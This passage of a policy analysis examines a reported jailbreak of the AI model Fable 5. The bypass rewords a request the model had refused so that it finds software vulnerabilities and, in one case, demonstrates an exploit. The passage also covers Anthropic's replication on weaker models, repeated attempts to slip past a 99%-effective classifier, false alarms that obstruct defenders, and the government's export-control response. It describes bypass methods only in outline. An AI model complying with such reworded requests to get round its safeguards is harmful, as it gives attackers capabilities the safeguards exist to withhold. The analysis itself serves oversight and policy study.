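The exploit demonstration is the most important addition. Anthropic presumably knew about it on 12 June, because it said then that it had reviewed the report it believed was behind the directive. Leaving it out made the finding sound milder than it was. Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. That is hard to reconcile with its later statement that the technique allowed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

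Moussouris's description suggests one way to reconcile them. A script that tests a patch usually tries to trigger the flaw and checks that nothing happens. The same script demonstrates the flaw when it is run on the unpatched program. If the demonstration was of this kind, it was similar to code that defenders write every day. But Anthropic didn't say whether the code only crashed a program, which is the second tier of ExploitBench, or took control of it, which is the fifth.

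If Moussouris's description is right, some of the "previously known" flaws in the report were known only to the researchers who had planted them. A model could not have learned about those from its training data, so finding them took at least some skill. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions planted flaws.

### Which models could do the same

Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, all of them less capable than Fable 5:

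| Model | Named as finding the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | – | Yes |

A dash doesn't mean that the model failed. Anthropic named the three models only as examples, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, so if it can write this code, the code is poor evidence of a dangerous new ability.

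However, Anthropic didn't publish its prompts or say how many times it ran each model. "Could identify" is true of a model that succeeds every time and of one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If each model ran once and succeeded, the 95% interval for its true success rate would start at 2.5%. Ten successes in ten runs would raise the lower bound to 69%. It is also unclear whether the models had to find the vulnerable code themselves, and whether Anthropic told them which flaw to demonstrate.

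Figures for false positives are also missing, so nobody can tell whether an attacker using Kimi K2.7 would have to sort through far more bad reports than one using Fable 5 to find the same flaws.

Nobody appears to have published Amazon's report, and no outside group has announced a replication. Moussouris read the paper but doesn't describe rerunning the tests. In late June, CNAS still considered the jailbreak's severity contested.

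There is also a gap in the public evidence about the other companies' calls. On 12 June Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, and Anthropic's replication covers only Amazon's findings. CNAS mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. The public evidence doesn't show whether they used different techniques or got more dangerous output.

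### Putting the evaluator's questions to the case

The software and Fable 5's safeguards both had real flaws. The software contained known or planted vulnerabilities, and the model refused a request but then did much the same work under another description. Even if the model was right to help the second time, as Moussouris would say, its safeguards were inconsistent.

The vulnerabilities were not severe from a maintainer's point of view, because the known ones were already public and the planted ones were in code that nobody used. The severity of the bypass is harder to judge because it depends on the worst thing Fable 5 would do when someone used the bypass. Researchers can use planted and known flaws to check whether a safeguard holds, but they learn little about whether the model could find something new and dangerous. The published evidence supports a low rating, and the exploit demonstration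 is the main reason to doubt it.

Nobody has published how often the technique worked before Anthropic blocked it. Anthropic must have tried it many times to measure how well its new classifier performs, but it reported only the result after the fix. The rewording took little skill and the scripts took several manual steps, so finding flaws this way was probably much easier to repeat than producing a demonstration, which Fable 5 did in only one case.

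Anthropic called the bypass "narrow", which is accurate for the tasks it unlocked. In the public accounts, it got Fable 5 to find and repair flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Nobody has reported that it produced malware, helped to evade detection or chained flaws into a larger attack. But the bypass may work on a broad range of programs, since it worked on both open-source programs and newly written code, and users can give Fable 5 any code they have.

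If Anthropic's replication is sound, attackers could have got all the help described in Amazon's report from Kimi K2.7 instead. The case for calling the jailbreak minor depends mostly on that finding, and Anthropic had an interest in it because its product was offline.

### AISLE's argument in Anthropic's hands

In April, AISLE argued that Mythos Preview's famous discoveries were less special than they looked because small, cheap models could recognise the same flaws. Anthropic used the same form of argument in June, saying that Fable 5's findings were less dangerous than they looked because weaker models could find the same flaws. In both cases, models that perform equally well on a few chosen flaws could still differ greatly on harder ones.

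Anthropic's test is stronger than AISLE's. It is probably a fairer comparison, because Amazon had given Fable 5 the vulnerable code, whereas AISLE gave its models the isolated function even though Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. Anthropic's test also went beyond recognizing the flaw. All eight models reproduced the exploit demonstration, while nobody ran the exploits that AISLE's models had proposed.

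The most important difference is what AISLE and Anthropic each had to prove. AISLE was disputing a general claim about a model's ability, which a few matching examples can't refute, while Anthropic was disputing what one report showed. If the flaws in Amazon's report are the evidence that the bypass was dangerous, and an open-weight model can find them all, that evidence is much weaker.

But Anthropic published less than AISLE. A reader could test one of AISLE's models on the corrected FreeBSD code and find that it raised a false alarm. Nobody can check Anthropic's result in this way without the code and the prompts.

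Anthropic's argument also does not establish that the bypass was harmless. Fable 5 with the bypass and Kimi K2.7 could both find all 20 flaws in a test like Amazon's, yet on 20 subtle flaws that nobody has found before, Fable 5 could find six and Kimi none. A replication on the first 20 would show no difference, although an attacker would care only about those six. This is plausible because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic says in the same post that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic's conclusion that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is therefore well supported for the code Amazon tested but largely untested for anything harder.

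So the administration inferred too much from the bypass. Anthropic also inferred too much from the replication, but its error is smaller because it produced a comparison, while the government has published no evidence that the technique gave anyone an ability they lacked.

### The new classifier

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, and the government settled for the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes it to Claude Opus 4.8.

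The 99% figure covers one technique, so it doesn't measure resistance to a new one. If the misses are random, an attacker who tries 100 times has up to a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once. Anthropic says the information the model reveals in such cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it, a blocked user could get the same answer from that weaker model. The classifier therefore adds almost no protection for flaws like those in Amazon's report. It is useful only if the technique could also have led Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, a possibility that Anthropic's replication left open.

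This means more false alarms for legitimate users, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that the routine coding and debugging these false alarms interrupt is the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She had predicted in June that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Her doubt that it could be fixed looks too strong, since Anthropic did block the technique. She was right that the fix would weaken the model for defenders, although nobody can say by how much without a false-alarm rate.

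Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it includes no test results. If it is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, which restricted the model while the old safeguards were in place.

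### Who made the assessment?

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI.

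His answer is compatible with CAISI's reported praise. Safeguards can be extraordinarily strong by the industry's standards and still be too weak for an unusually dangerous model. CAISI may also have done the testing that Anthropic describes after 12 June. But Kessler did not describe any test from before the directive, so outsiders can't tell whether the government had compared Fable 5 with other models or had relied on Amazon's report and Anthropic's warnings about Mythos.

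Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The government had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The government could therefore act within a day, but the process lacked a stage at which somebody might have asked what Kimi K2.7 could do.

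### What the government has changed since

Much of the new procedure was already planned when Fable 5 came out. President Trump had signed an executive order a week earlier, on 2 June. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that it gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for AI models. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement on two AI models.

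Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, so the framework is voluntary only in a limited sense.

Officials reviewed a draft with several large technology companies on 4 August. *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the thresholds and the list of trusted partners remained secret. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

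Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since a developer could train a model on them. Secret thresholds are harder to defend, because a developer outside the group can't tell in advance whether its model will count as dangerous, and outside researchers can't check whether the government treats similar models alike.

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that Moussouris describes as a way to coordinate scanning, validate findings and prioritise fixes. It deals with software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks.

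These changes mostly concern what happens before a release. The dispute over Fable 5 began two days after its release, when a credible company reported a bypass and officials had to decide how bad it was. CNAS had proposed a grading process for that situation, but nothing the administration had made public by mid-August included such a process.

*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models. It would therefore not cover Kimi K2.7, which by Anthropic's account could do everything described in the report that led to Fable 5's suspension.
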